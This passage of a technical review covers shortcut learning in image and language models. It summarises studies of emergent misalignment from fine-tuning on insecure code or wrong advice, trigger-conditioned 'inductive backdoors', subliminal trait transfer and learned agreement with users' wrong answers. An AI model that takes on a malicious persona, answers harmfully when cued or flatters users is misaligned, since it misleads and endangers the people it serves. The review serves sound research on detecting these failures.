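Kauffmann and colleagues did compare encoders on ordinary photographs. They trained linear classifiers to distinguish eight kinds of truck, using embeddings from CLIP, SimCLR, Barlow Twins (a method similar to SimCLR) and a network trained on ImageNet labels. Some pictures of garbage trucks had a text logo in the lower left corner. The researchers then added a similar logo to every test image without changing the trucks.

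CLIP's accuracy fell from 85.0% to 80.5%, dropping it from first place to second. None of the other three lost more than 0.6 percentage points. Trucks mistaken for garbage trucks now made up 55% of CLIP's errors, compared with under 15% for the others. The classifiers had all learned from the same photographs, so the difference came from the encoders. When the researchers switched off the ten internal features in CLIP that responded most strongly to text, accuracy was 85.0% both with and without the logo. Switching off 20 lowered it to 81.2% in both cases, presumably because some of those features also helped to recognise trucks.

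The fish test involved 16 kinds of fish, some of which people often hold up for the camera. BiLRP showed that CLIP matched such pictures by the person's face, and SimCLR and Barlow Twins by the person's body. SimCLR and Barlow Twins learn from random crops, and a person in the middle of a picture appears in most of them, which makes the person a convenient way to match two crops. The researchers kept only the test images with people in them and reweighted these so that no common class dominated:

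| Encoder | All fish images | Images with people, reweighted | Images without people |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 86.5% | 83.8% | 82.5% |
| SimCLR | 82.2% | 78.6% | 78.4% |
| Barlow Twins | 83.1% | 75.6% | 81.1% |
| Trained with labels | 86.2% | 84.2% | 81.9% |

This evidence is weaker than the logo test because the groups contain different photographs and may differ in difficulty. Every encoder did worse on both groups than on the full set, and only Barlow Twins did clearly worse with people than without. The errors are more informative, because when SimCLR and Barlow Twins misclassified pictures with people, over 70% of the time they predicted one of the six fish that most often appear with people, compared with 55% for the network trained with labels.

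Kauffmann and colleagues argue from these differences that an encoder's training method, as well as its data, determines which irrelevant signals it relies on. CLIP relies on text in images because the text helps it match images to captions, whereas SimCLR and Barlow Twins largely ignore a logo in the corner but emphasise whatever fills the centre. Choosing a different encoder can therefore replace one shortcut with another.

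### A harmless change in image resizing

A signal too fine for people to notice can also matter. Kauffmann and colleagues showed this with industrial inspection, where a program learns only from pictures of faultless products and flags any picture that differs too much from them. Their simplest detector, D2Neighbors, uses no pretrained encoder. It shrinks each picture to 224 by 224 pixels, measures its distance from each stored picture by adding up the squared differences between their pixels, and scores it by its distance to the nearest ones. On five kinds of product, including bottles, pills and wood, its average F1 score was 0.92. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of defects caught, and a perfect score is 1.

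The researchers then changed only the software that shrinks the pictures. The original method picked out individual pixels, which leaves a fine, noisy grain. The replacement blended neighbouring pixels, giving cleaner images. The F1 score fell to 0.80, and the share of defects missed rose from 4% to 26%. The grain, spread over the whole background, had contributed part of every picture's score. Without it, all the scores dropped, and many defective products no longer reached the alarm threshold.

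PatchCore, a more sophisticated detector that does use a pretrained image network, fell from 0.92 to 0.85. The researchers did not try this on medical images, but hospitals also replace scanners and update image-processing software, and people would not normally retest a model because picture quality had improved. Blurring every picture before training and use removed the fine grain. D2Neighbors then scored 0.94 with the old resizing software and 0.93 with the new, and PatchCore scored 0.97 and 0.96.

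## Unintended lessons in language model fine-tuning data

One team often writes or selects the examples in a text dataset, so they may share a tone, assumptions and sometimes a political slant, just as every image patch from one hospital shares that hospital's stain and scanner. A language model fine-tuned on the examples can learn all of these traits along with the task.

The usual training loss treats the task and the shared manner alike. For a prompt x and a sample answer made up of the tokens (words or pieces of words) y₁ to yₙ, the loss is

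−Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Training lowers the loss, a sum over the sample answer's tokens, by making those tokens more probable. Suppose an answer about pensions contains 40 tokens of sound advice and 10 of complaint about taxes. The developers want the model to learn only the advice, but all 50 tokens enter the loss in the same way.

Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* that training can even push a model harder towards the unwanted manner shared by the examples than towards the task. They split the loss into one term for the task content and another for the manner, given that content. If the pretrained model gives the content a probability of 0.5 and the manner a probability of 0.01, the terms are −log 0.5 ≈ 0.7 and −log 0.01 ≈ 4.6, so most of the possible improvement comes from learning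 the manner. The manner should also push the weights in the same direction in every example, whereas a varied task pushes them in many directions. Both points are assumptions that some datasets will not satisfy.

### The curator's intent as a common cause

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues describe the problem with a diagram like the one for the 4,000 X-rays:

task ← curator's intent → persona

The persona is the kind of speaker that the text suggests, such as a patient teacher or a saboteur. Whoever curates the data determines both the task and the persona, so the curator's intent is a confounder, as the choice of hospital was. Only some of the X-rays had a dark border, but every example here has the persona, so it is constant within the dataset and cannot be correlated with anything there. The link between task and persona appears only when the dataset is compared with the much wider range of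 text used in pretraining, where people in many different voices do the same task.

To explain how the persona could affect unrelated answers, they write the model's response y to a prompt x as a mixture over personas p:

P(y | x) = Σₚ P(y | x, p) P(p | x)

Suppose a model has two personas, an ordinary assistant that never gives a harmful answer to a given question and a malicious one that gives a harmful answer 80% of the time. Before fine-tuning, the malicious persona has a weight P(p | x) of 0.1%, so the model gives a harmful answer 0.08% of the time. If fine-tuning raises the weight to 25%, the rate becomes 0.25 × 0.8 = 20%, although neither persona has changed.

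This formula is true of any model, so it can't by itself explain why a persona spreads. Fine-tuning on code might raise the malicious persona's weight only for requests about code. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues assume that the weight rises for every prompt, which only experiments can establish.

### Insecure code and harmful answers

The best-known experiment is by Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python code. Every sample answer contained a security vulnerability that the user had not asked for and was not warned about. The researchers then asked the model questions unrelated to code, such as "How do I make a quick buck?" *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that the fine-tuned model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. Another model,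 used as a judge, scored about 20% of its answers as misaligned, meaning contrary to human values. When the researchers reworded the questions to resemble coding tasks, the rate was 65%. In the two-persona example, a 65% rate would require a weight of 81% for the malicious persona.

Two control datasets helped narrow down the cause. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure answers but changed the requests so that the user asked for vulnerable code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Neither produced broad misalignment, so learning to write vulnerable code is not enough to cause the effect.

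Gilligan-Lee and colleagues interpret the educational control as an experiment on the confounder in which the task stays the same but the curator's intent changes, and the persona changes with it. But the assistant's answers are the same in both datasets, so the malicious persona must come from the mismatch between what the user wanted and what the assistant supplied, rather than from the wording of the answers. Betley and colleagues explained that the educational request makes the assistant's behaviour understandable without malice. The task also arguably changed, since supplying a vulnerability on request is a different act from inserting one without telling the user.

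The 20% figure comes from eight questions that the researchers had picked because the answers were interesting, but on 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6%, as Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*. They reproduced the effect in GPT-4o and then tried 12 open models with 4 to 671 billion weights, comparing versions fine-tuned on insecure and on secure code. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, both with more than 200 billion weights, were significantly more misaligned after insecure code in both of two training runs. Three others were significantly more misaligned in only one of the runs.

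The measured rate of misalignment depends at least as much on the scoring method as on the model. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the effect in the original study was strongest in GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open coding model. When Gilligan-Lee and colleagues repeated the experiment on the Qwen model, the judge scored 59.1% of all its answers as misaligned, but only 4.0% after they removed incoherent ones. Most of the answers scored as misaligned were therefore incoherent. The effect is real, but its rate is hard to interpret without knowing which questions and filter were used.

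### What changes when the data are mixed

Every example in Betley and colleagues' data showed the same behaviour, so nothing in the data limited it to code. Dubiński and colleagues tested data that did include such a limit, by fine-tuning GPT-4o on a mixture of the insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. The table shows the share of misaligned answers when the original eight questions were asked as written, and when cues from the training data were added. For the mixtures, the cue was an instruction to give the answer as a Python string.

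| Fine-tuning data | Model | Questions as written | Questions with a cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code only | GPT-4o | 20% | 65% |
| 90% insecure code, 10% conversation | GPT-4o | Below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| 20% insecure code, 80% conversation | GPT-4o | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| Insecure code, educational requests | GPT-4.1 | Near zero | 7.1% |
| Secure code | GPT-4.1 | Near zero | Near zero |

When ordinary conversation made up a tenth of the data, the model gave almost no harmful answers to ordinary questions, but it still gave them to questions that looked like code. The persona now varied within the data, and the prompt's format predicted when it would appear, so the format became a spurious signal like the dark border.

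A second dataset, made up of recipes, shows this more simply. A recipe contained a poisonous ingredient if and only if it contained fish. When GPT-4o was fine-tuned on a version with 20% poisonous recipes, it gave no misaligned answers to someone bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to someone bored on a fishing trip were misaligned. A cue about the sea had triggered misaligned behaviour well beyond recipes.

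The educational control was also less effective than it first appeared. Fine-tuning on the educational requests prevented broad misalignment on the original questions. But when the researchers presented those questions as material for a class, with wording that resembled the fine-tuning requests, GPT-4.1, a later OpenAI model, gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time, compared with 0.3% for GPT-4o.

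### Wrong advice, a hidden biography and polite agreement

Fine-tuning on data other than code can also make a model broadly misaligned. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics, with correct and incorrect answers to each. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on the incorrect answers in any field made it broadly misaligned, while fine-tuning on the correct ones did not. After training on incorrect answers about car maintenance, the model suggested that someone who needed money quickly rob a bank. Subtle errors had a slightly stronger effect than absurd ones.

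Language models wrote almost all of these datasets. This may exaggerate the problem, as it seems to have done with the machine-written hypotheses for SNLI. When Wang and colleagues used human-written text, they found broad misalignment only if the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned.

The shared property can also be a fact about the speaker that no single example reveals. For *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), Betley, Cocola and colleagues wrote 90 questions and answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer. They mixed these with about 3,000 ordinary examples and gave only the 90 a distinctive format. Liking Wagner is weak evidence of who is speaking, but the evidence adds up when every answer points to the same person. If each answer were twice as likely from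 Hitler as from someone else, and the answers were independent, ten of them would multiply the odds by 1,024. Dubiński and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 models trained on these data. When a question used the distinctive format, the models gave Hitler as their name 31% of the time, and 11% of their answers to the eight standard questions were misaligned. Without the format, they behaved normally.

A dataset can teach a bad habit even if every answer in it is correct. For *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) fine-tuned models on about 20 problems that asked for the greatest common divisor of two numbers. In each one, the user proposed the right answer and the assistant confirmed it. The rules "check the arithmetic" and "agree with the user" fit these examples equally well. When users later proposed wrong answers, the models agreed with them 77.6% of the time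 on average, excluding runs in which fine-tuning had failed to produce the habit. Adding problems in which the assistant corrects a wrong answer would separate the two rules, because only "check the arithmetic" would fit them.

### Political drift from financial advice

The wrong advice and the insecure code were deliberately bad answers. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues also tested a case closer to ordinary practice, where the intended task is harmless and the slant comes from real people. They filtered a collection of Reddit posts about personal finance to 16,358 documents and had GPT-4o classify each one's political leaning. For training, they took all 2,385 right-leaning documents, 1,022 neutral ones and no left-leaning ones. This raised the right-leaning share from 15% in the filtered collection to 70% in the training set.

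They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, on this set with LoRA, then had it continue 600 passages on subjects such as healthcare, immigration and gun control. A judge scored each continuation 1 if it leaned right, 0 if it leaned left and 0.5 if it was neutral or mixed. The average score rose from 0.336 before fine-tuning to 0.473 after. When asked to continue a sentence about the proper role of government, the original model wrote about education and disaster relief, while the fine-tuned model wrote that some legislators were trying to force Americans into socialism.

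The average does not show that the model became right-wing, because a model that wrote only neutral text would score 0.5, and some of the rise could come from losing a leftward lean. The researchers also did not fine-tune a model on a politically balanced sample of the same posts, which would have shown how much of the shift came from Reddit's general style. The substance of the model's financial advice got worse, falling from 1.69 to 0.77 on a five-point scale, so the model seems to have learned more about how people on these forums talk than about what they know about money.

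### Restaurant reviews and further training

Africa and Mani built a more conventional spurious correlation to see whether later training would remove it. They kept only positive restaurant reviews that mentioned the ambience and negative ones that did not, so every training review fit the rule that a mention of ambience means a positive review. They fine-tuned models on 2,019 of these reviews to rate sentiment from 0 to 4, then tested them on 4,279 reviews that all broke the rule.

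On average, the models followed the ambience rule on 40.3% of the test reviews, where a model that used only the ambience would follow it on all of them and a perfect judge of sentiment on none. The models would have misjudged some of these reviews even without the shortcut, and the study doesn't give a rate for models trained on unfiltered reviews, so 40.3% is an upper estimate of how often the shortcut decided the answer. The models still got most of the test reviews right even though nothing in the fine-tuning data contradicted the rule, probably because they had learned a good deal about sentiment in pretraining.

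The researchers then applied consistency training, which trains a model to give answers that are consistent with each other. In the most common form, the model answers new prompts, a rule selects some of its answers, and fine-tuning continues on those. In models with 7 to 20 billion weights, five methods of this kind changed the 40.3% by an average of −3.9 to +2.5 percentage points, and individual runs varied much more. Across all methods and model sizes, reliance on the ambience fell in about half the runs (86 of 173).

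This would be expected if the new reviews fit the same rule. The counts suggest that they came from the other half of the filtered set, where a model gives the same rating whether it follows the ambience or the sentiment. Its own answers would then contain no evidence against the shortcut. The same kind of training did affect other learned habits, reducing emergent misalignment in 72% of runs but agreement with users' wrong answers in only 25%.

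In the largest models, which have 70 billion weights, however, reliance on the ambience fell in nine of ten runs, by 25.5 points on average. These runs used only two fine-tuned models, each with five methods, and the researchers had trained both models with a lower learning rate, so it is too early to credit the improvement to size.

### A preference that passes through numbers

In all of these datasets, a careful reader could in principle have noticed the unwanted property. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) described a case in *Subliminal Learning* in which no reader could. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment in the following steps:

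1. A prompt tells a "teacher" model that it loves cats.
2. The teacher continues sequences of three-digit numbers.
3. Software discards any output that contains anything except numbers and separators.
4. The researchers fine-tune a "student", a fresh copy of the same model, on 10,000 of the remaining sequences.
5. They ask the student for its favourite animal, and it names cats more often than before.

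Cloud and colleagues found that the preference generally did not pass between models with different base models. A linear model suggests why. Let the base model have weights w and the teacher w + d, where d is the change that gave the teacher its trait. If the student also starts at w, its output on an input x differs from the teacher's by d·x. One step of training to match the teacher changes the student's weights by η(d·x)x, where η is the learning rate. The overlap of this change with d is

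η(d·x)²

which is never negative. Whatever the inputs are about, the student moves towards the teacher's trait or not at all. If the student starts at other weights w′, the overlap becomes η[(d·x)² + ((w − w′)·x)(d·x)]. The second term can be negative and larger than the first, so the guarantee disappears. Cloud and colleagues proved a similar result for neural networks in general, for a sufficiently small training step.

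The proof concerns a teacher whose weights have changed, but in Nief and colleagues' experiments the teacher's preference came only from its prompt. The proof also guarantees only the direction of the effect, which may be too small to notice, and Nief and colleagues found the effect fragile. It was strongest at intermediate LoRA ranks (r, the width of the added matrices), though the best rank depended on the animal, and it vanished when they fine-tuned all the weights. They could not check whether this also holds for the OpenAI models in which Cloud and colleagues had found the effect most reliably, because OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

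The effect also depended on the system prompt, the instructions that precede a conversation. One student, fine-tuned under Qwen's standard system prompt, was meant to develop a preference for wolves. It mentioned them in 50.4% of its answers under the same system prompt and in 12.9% with none, compared with 8.9% before fine-tuning. For cats and eagles, switching off the LoRA weights only where the word "Qwen" appeared in the prompt removed most of the effect. An incidental feature of the training prompts had become a cue, as the Python format had in the mixed datasets.

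Africa and Mani also tried to study subliminal learning but stopped because fewer than 20% of their 25 runs transferred a preference. This result is weak evidence about hidden transfer, since their training examples asked for a favourite animal and openly answered "owl".

### Whether these are spurious correlations

The restaurant reviews fit the definition exactly, since ambience predicts the rating perfectly only because the researchers removed the exceptions. The financial posts fit it well, as nothing about pensions requires a political opinion. Subliminal learning fits it partly, since the link between certain numbers and a preference for cats exists only because of how the researchers generated the data. But the numbers pass on the preference only to a model with the right starting weights, so the signal depends on the model as well as the text.

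Emergent misalignment is harder to classify. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues call the malicious persona spurious because they assume that writing vulnerable code and having malicious intentions are independent in the pretraining text. That may be true of vulnerable code in general, most of which people write by mistake, but it is much less plausible for an assistant that repeatedly supplies such code without warning. Dubiński and colleagues cite a proposal from researchers at Anthropic that models acquire an association between such behaviour and misalignment during pretraining. If so, the model's generalisation from its examples is reasonable, and the fault lies in what the developers trained it to imitate. The bad advice about cars is hard to classify for the same reason.

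Experiments with reinforcement learning support this second reading. Wang and colleagues trained o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, by rewarding it for incorrect answers. It received only scores for its own answers, with no sample answers whose persona it could copy, yet it became broadly misaligned. In its written reasoning, it sometimes took on a character such as a "bad boy". The researchers also compared GPT-4o's internal activity before and after fine-tuning and found a feature for a "toxic persona". Strengthening this feature made the original model misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. This agrees with the mixture formula, but suggests that a model can infer the persona from what it is trained to do, without a curator's voice in the text.

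A rival explanation, given in *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, is that narrow fine-tuning weakens a model's earlier safety training. Schreiber and Goldstein found some support for this, since models that were better aligned at the start deteriorated more, though they caution that such models may simply be more sensitive to any fine-tuning. However, when Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training, it became about as misaligned as the standard version. Weakened safety training also does not easily explain why the same insecure answers did so much less harm when they followed an educational request.

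Schreiber and Goldstein attribute the misalignment to overtraining. They saved copies of each model during fine-tuning and looked for the last one that was no more misaligned than its counterpart trained on secure code. On average, that copy had already learned 93% of the insecure coding task. This appears to conflict with the account by Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, in which the persona produces the largest gradients and so should be learned early, as shortcuts in image networks usually are. The two can be reconciled if the persona's weight grows from the start but has to become fairly large before it changes many answers. Wang and colleagues give some evidence for this. They could sometimes tell from the toxic persona feature that a fine-tuning procedure would cause misalignment before it showed in the model's answers. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues also report that GRASP, a method that stops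 training from strengthening the single most prominent direction of change, prevented the misaligned answers while preserving nearly all of the coding skill. That result would be hard to explain if learning the task and learning the persona were the same thing.

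## Why a deployed model does not show which signals it uses

A deployed classifier gives its users a label and usually a score. For a chest X-ray, neither shows whether the model relied on the lungs or on the border of the image, and the developers often don't know either.

### The internal test contains the same confounder

The dark border predicts the label equally well in the training data and in an internal test set, so the border-only classifier scored 95% on the test set. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* points out that validation images usually contain the same correlations as the training images. Developers who keep the version with the best validation accuracy may therefore be selecting for the shortcut.

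*When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) measured how much such a test can overstate a text classifier's performance. The classifier was a logistic regression trained to recognise malicious prompts from the internal activations of Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model. Its AUC was 0.997 on new prompts from the training datasets, but 0.912 on datasets held out entirely from training. This means that it misranked 3 in 1,000 pairs of malicious and harmless prompts in the first case and 88 in the second. The test on the training datasets did not reveal this loss, some of which may come from kinds of attack that the training data lacked.

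### Many rules fit the same data

The border in the 4,000 X-rays predicts the label better than the lungs do, but sometimes two signals predict it equally well, and the data give no reason to prefer either. Suppose the lungs x and the border z are both +1 for every ill patient in the data and −1 for every healthy one, and a model's score is ax + bz. Since x and z are always equal in these data, the weights affect the score only through their sum, a + b. The weights (4, 0), (2, 2) and (0, 4) therefore give identical answers on the training data and the internal test. For a healthy patient with a dark border (x = −1, z = +1), the scores are −4, 0 and 4, which correspond to pneumonia probabilities of 2%, 50% and 98%.

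Each training update changes both weights by the same amount because their inputs are equal, so a − b keeps the value set by the random starting weights. As a result, one training run can favour the lungs while another favours the border.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. They tested for this by training sets of models that differed only in random choices, such as the seed for the starting weights. If the procedure is underspecified, the models should score alike on that held-out data but differently on other data, whereas if a shortcut is the best predictor, they should all fail in much the same way.

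The researchers fine-tuned one large pretrained image network on ImageNet 30 times. Across the 30 models, accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.09 percentage points on ordinary test images and 1.9 points on images with altered contrast. They also fine-tuned ten models, starting from ImageNet weights, to detect diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease. The models' AUCs varied more on photographs from a camera type absent from training than on the standard test set. The set from the new camera type had only 287 images, but a statistical check suggested that the small sample did not explain the difference (p = 0.007).

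To test for one shortcut in language models, the researchers pretrained BERT five times and fine-tuned each version 20 times to work out whom a pronoun refers to. All 100 models were between 96.0% and 96.5% accurate. The researchers then measured how closely each model's choices followed the real share of women in each occupation, information the task did not require the models to use. This correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51 and had almost no relation to accuracy. Models that shared a pretraining run tended to be similar, so some of the variation arose during pretraining.

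Later work suggests that the size of the effect depends heavily on the setting. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained 1,000 networks on ImageNet and corrected for the noise that a limited test set adds. The standard deviation of accuracy was 0.034 percentage points on images like those in training and 0.257 points on sketches of the same objects. Seeds mattered more on the sketches, but even there the best and worst of 50 networks would probably differ by only a little over a point.

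Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, found much larger differences. They pretrained 278 small networks, differing only in seed, on statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. They then fine-tuned each network to calculate angles between lines joining cities, using examples in which the cities were either all in the Americas or all outside. On new examples of the same kind, median accuracy was 89%. On examples that mixed the two regions, accuracy ranged from 7% to 50%. Pretraining loss gave little help in choosing a network. Only two of the 27 networks with the lowest loss were among the 15 that generalised best, about as many as expected by chance. The fine-tuning seed usually mattered much less than the pretraining seed.

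The task was artificial, and most of the networks generalised poorly. Still, the experiment supports D'Amour and colleagues' view that the results of a stress test apply to one trained model and not to the procedure that produced it. A hospital that receives a retrained version of a model therefore can't rely on tests of the old one. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) used simulations to show that variation between seeds also increases the evidence needed to claim that one medical imaging model beats another.

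### Weights have no labels

Access to the weights does not settle which signals a model uses, because nothing in training assigns a weight to a concept. The two-input model with weights (3, 4) was easy to read only because its inputs had names, lungs and border. An encoder could just as well output their sum, u, and their difference, v = lungs − border. The last layer would then need the weights 3.5 and −0.5, because

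3.5u − 0.5v = 3 × lungs + 4 × border

The model gives exactly the same answers, but neither weight now corresponds to the border. In a real network, a border could slightly change hundreds of the numbers in the embedding.

Two networks can also produce similar outputs from different internal representations. Yang and Park trained two of their poorly generalising networks to copy the outputs of one that generalised well. The outputs became more alike, but after fine-tuning, accuracy on the mixed examples was still about 7%. When they trained the networks to copy the good network's internal representation instead, accuracy rose to 27% and 28%.

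### Confidence comes from the shortcut too

A model is well calibrated if, among the cases to which it gives a 95% probability of disease, 95% have the disease. Suppose the border-only classifier gives 95% for every dark border and 5% for every light one. It is perfectly calibrated on the internal test. On data where border and label are independent, it gives the same probabilities but is right only half the time, because its confidence reflects how well the border predicted the label in the training data. A doctor who reviews only the uncertain cases would never see these errors, since the model gives every case a probability of 95% or 5%.

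Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, trained classifiers on a frozen encoder that others had pretrained on chest X-rays. For collapsed lungs in the NIH images, the AUC was 0.839, but the probabilities were overconfident. Among patients without a collapsed lung, the classifier was more confident about images that contained a chest drain. The researchers see this as a sign of a shortcut, but they measured confidence as distance from 50%, which doesn't show whether the drain raised or lowered the predicted probability of a collapsed lung. The drain labels for these patients were also unreliable. Three of the five images the researchers checked by eye had a drain despite the label "no drain".

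Disagreement between models can be a better warning. In *Trust Me, I Know the Way*, Wimmer, Bischl and Bothmann (2025) trained groups of three networks to sort handwritten digits from 1 to 9 into three classes, using images in which a colour indicated the class. They then showed the networks zeros, which belong to none of the classes. When the colour had been a strong enough shortcut, the networks were almost fully confident but contradicted one another on most images. But a clinic that runs one model sees only the confidence. Disagreement can also disappear if every network learns the same shortcut. Wimmer and colleagues saw signs of this late in training when a single coloured pixel always indicated the class.

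### Who can see what

To trace an error back to the choice of hospital, someone has to compare the training data, the model and the results in use. Usually no one has all three. For a medical product that a hospital buys, access is typically as follows:

| | Data | Weights | Outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model's developer | Pretraining data | Base model only | None |
| Fine-tuner | Fine-tuning data; pretraining data only if public | Whole model, unless a hosted service did the training | Test labels and whatever customers report |
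| Deploying organisation | Its own inputs | Usually none | Its own patients' results, often late or incomplete |
| Outside auditor | Public datasets and summaries | Only if someone publishes or supplies them | Only if the deploying organisation shares them |

Developers may also lack records they should have. If they drop the hospital's name when they pool X-rays, they can no longer calculate how well the hospital alone predicts the label. Public documents contain little information even about testing. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* examined 691 devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared by 2023. The documents reported test locations for 18.4% of the devices, the demographics of the test patients for 4.5% and an assessment of bias for 8.7%.

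European law makes the manufacturer responsible for collecting performance data throughout a device's life, as the European Society of Radiology explains in *AI medical device post-market surveillance regulations*. But the manufacturer needs hospitals to supply the diagnoses.

### Why a shortcut can go unnoticed

A shortcut keeps working as long as the correlation behind it holds where the model is used. Suppose a hospital sees 1,000 patients a month, half of them with pneumonia, and scans its sickest patients on a machine that leaves a dark border on the image. Of the 500 images with dark borders, 475 show pneumonia, as do 25 of the other 500. The border-only classifier makes 50 mistakes a month, so it is 95% accurate in local checks.

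The hospital then starts assigning patients to scanners at random. Half of the patients are still ill and half of the images still have dark borders, so the classifier flags 500 patients a month with the same confidence as before. But it now makes 500 mistakes a month. Counting alerts, averaging scores or tracking the share of dark borders would not reveal the increase. If final diagnoses take three months to reach whoever checks the model, it will have made 1,350 extra mistakes by then.

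A new scanner that leaves no dark border would be easier to notice because the alerts would stop, but most equipment changes have subtler effects. New resizing software, for example, made an inspection program miss a quarter of defects. Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification*, warn that a new scanner or a software update can harm clinical performance even if the AUC stays the same. Pen marks similarly caused many false alarms in the melanoma classifier but lowered its AUC only slightly.

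How soon anyone can detect a failure depends on when the true answers, or labels, arrive. According to *Validation is not enough*, a study of deployed clinical AI, sepsis labels typically take days to weeks because staff have to code or review patients' records. Labels for cancer screening take far longer, because a missed tumour may not be discovered for years.

If a model misses a patient's illness, the error can go unrecorded because the patient may have no further tests. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* points out that hospitals lose their usual audits of disagreements between readers if software reports X-rays without a radiologist. It suggests having radiologists read a random sample of the X-rays that the software labels normal. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* reports that hospitals currently often monitor radiology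 AI manually and reactively, through complaints, retrospective audits and incident reports.

### Evidence from systems in use

Miller, Stapelberg and colleagues (2025), in *Market-approved convolutional neural network tasked with classifying skin lesions*, tested a commercial melanoma classifier in two Australian skin cancer clinics. The paper lists the 2019 pen-mark experiment among earlier studies of the same device. Doctors photographed 373 suspected melanomas, then removed them for laboratory diagnosis. They looked up the classifier's score only after the consultation, so it could not influence their decisions.

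The classifier caught 72 of the 114 melanomas (63.2%) and cleared 139 of the 259 benign lesions (53.7%). Its AUC was 0.615 at one clinic and 0.602 at the other. Its overall accuracy was 56.6%. Calling every lesion benign would have been 69.4% accurate but would have missed every melanoma. American and European studies of the device had reported that it caught 81.6% to 97.1% of melanomas.

This is good evidence that the classifier was of little help with the lesions these doctors found suspicious, but it does not show why. Every benign lesion in the study had already worried an expert, so the test was harder than one that includes ordinary moles. The melanomas were also early, none thicker than a millimetre. Miller and colleagues suggest that the training images may not suit Australian patients, but the manufacturer keeps the images and the algorithm private. A shortcut is another possible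 cause, but the study did not compare images with and without a suspected signal.

*The silent trial* describes a model for detecting obstructed kidneys whose performance fell sharply when its developers ran it on new patients, without using its answers in the patients' care. The new patients were younger, more of them had obstructed right kidneys, and their images looked different after the same processing. Adding age and kidney side to the model improved the AUC only slightly, which suggests that these two factors were not the main problem.

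*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* evaluated a Google system on 115,973 British mammograms with 39 months of follow-up. It caught 54.1% of cancers, compared with 43.7% for the first human reader. But when the researchers ran the system at 12 sites without letting it affect care, the incoming data differed enough that they had to reset its threshold. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* studied one algorithm on three types of machine and found that setting a separate threshold for each type cut the number of flagged mammograms by nearly a third. The type of machine evidently affected the scores, but this doesn't mean the algorithm had learned to associate a type of machine with cancer.

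Even close monitoring may be slow to find a pattern. Cook, Klug and colleagues (2026), in *State of the AI*, describe how the Mayo Clinic monitors 17 imaging algorithms that it developed. One of them, which outlines arteries in the head and neck, often failed to produce any output during 2024. Staff reported the failures as they happened, but each case looked different. Only the annual review traced them to large images with thin slices, which mostly came from a new type of scanner. A wrong output that looked normal would have been harder to notice than a missing one.

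### How often developers test elsewhere

Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models*, used GPT-4.1 to extract details from 1,227 FDA decision summaries for approved devices. The share that mentioned testing at several sites rose from 20% to over 50%, while the share that mentioned prospective testing, on patients recruited for the purpose, stayed near 10%. GPT-4.1's answers about multi-site testing matched those of human readers in 86% to 90% of cases.

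Testing at several sites may not be external testing, since the same sites may have supplied the training data. It can even overstate a model's performance, as it did when Zech and colleagues mixed patients from Mount Sinai and NIH. The summaries therefore do not show how many devices have passed a test on data from new sources, and a model that relies on chest drains as a shortcut could still pass such a test.

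Evidence about patients' health is much rarer. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez et al., 2026) looked for registered trials of every AI device the FDA had authorised by December 5, 2025. It found trials for 34 devices (2.5%), including three of the 1,059 radiology devices. Only three devices had trials that measured outcomes such as deaths or serious illness. The search relied on trial links in FDA documents, so it may have missed some trials. The FDA also has unpublished monitoring data, which hospitals cannot see when choosing a device.

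## Finding candidate signals inside a fine-tuned model

Zech and colleagues suspected that their pneumonia networks were using the hospital an X-ray came from, so they could test for it. An auditor often has no such suspicion, and an image or text has too many properties to test one by one. Several methods narrow the search by examining how the model processes its inputs or how fine-tuning changed it. The auditor then has to test the candidates these methods produce by editing each suspected signal and checking whether the output changes.

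### From a score to an attribution map

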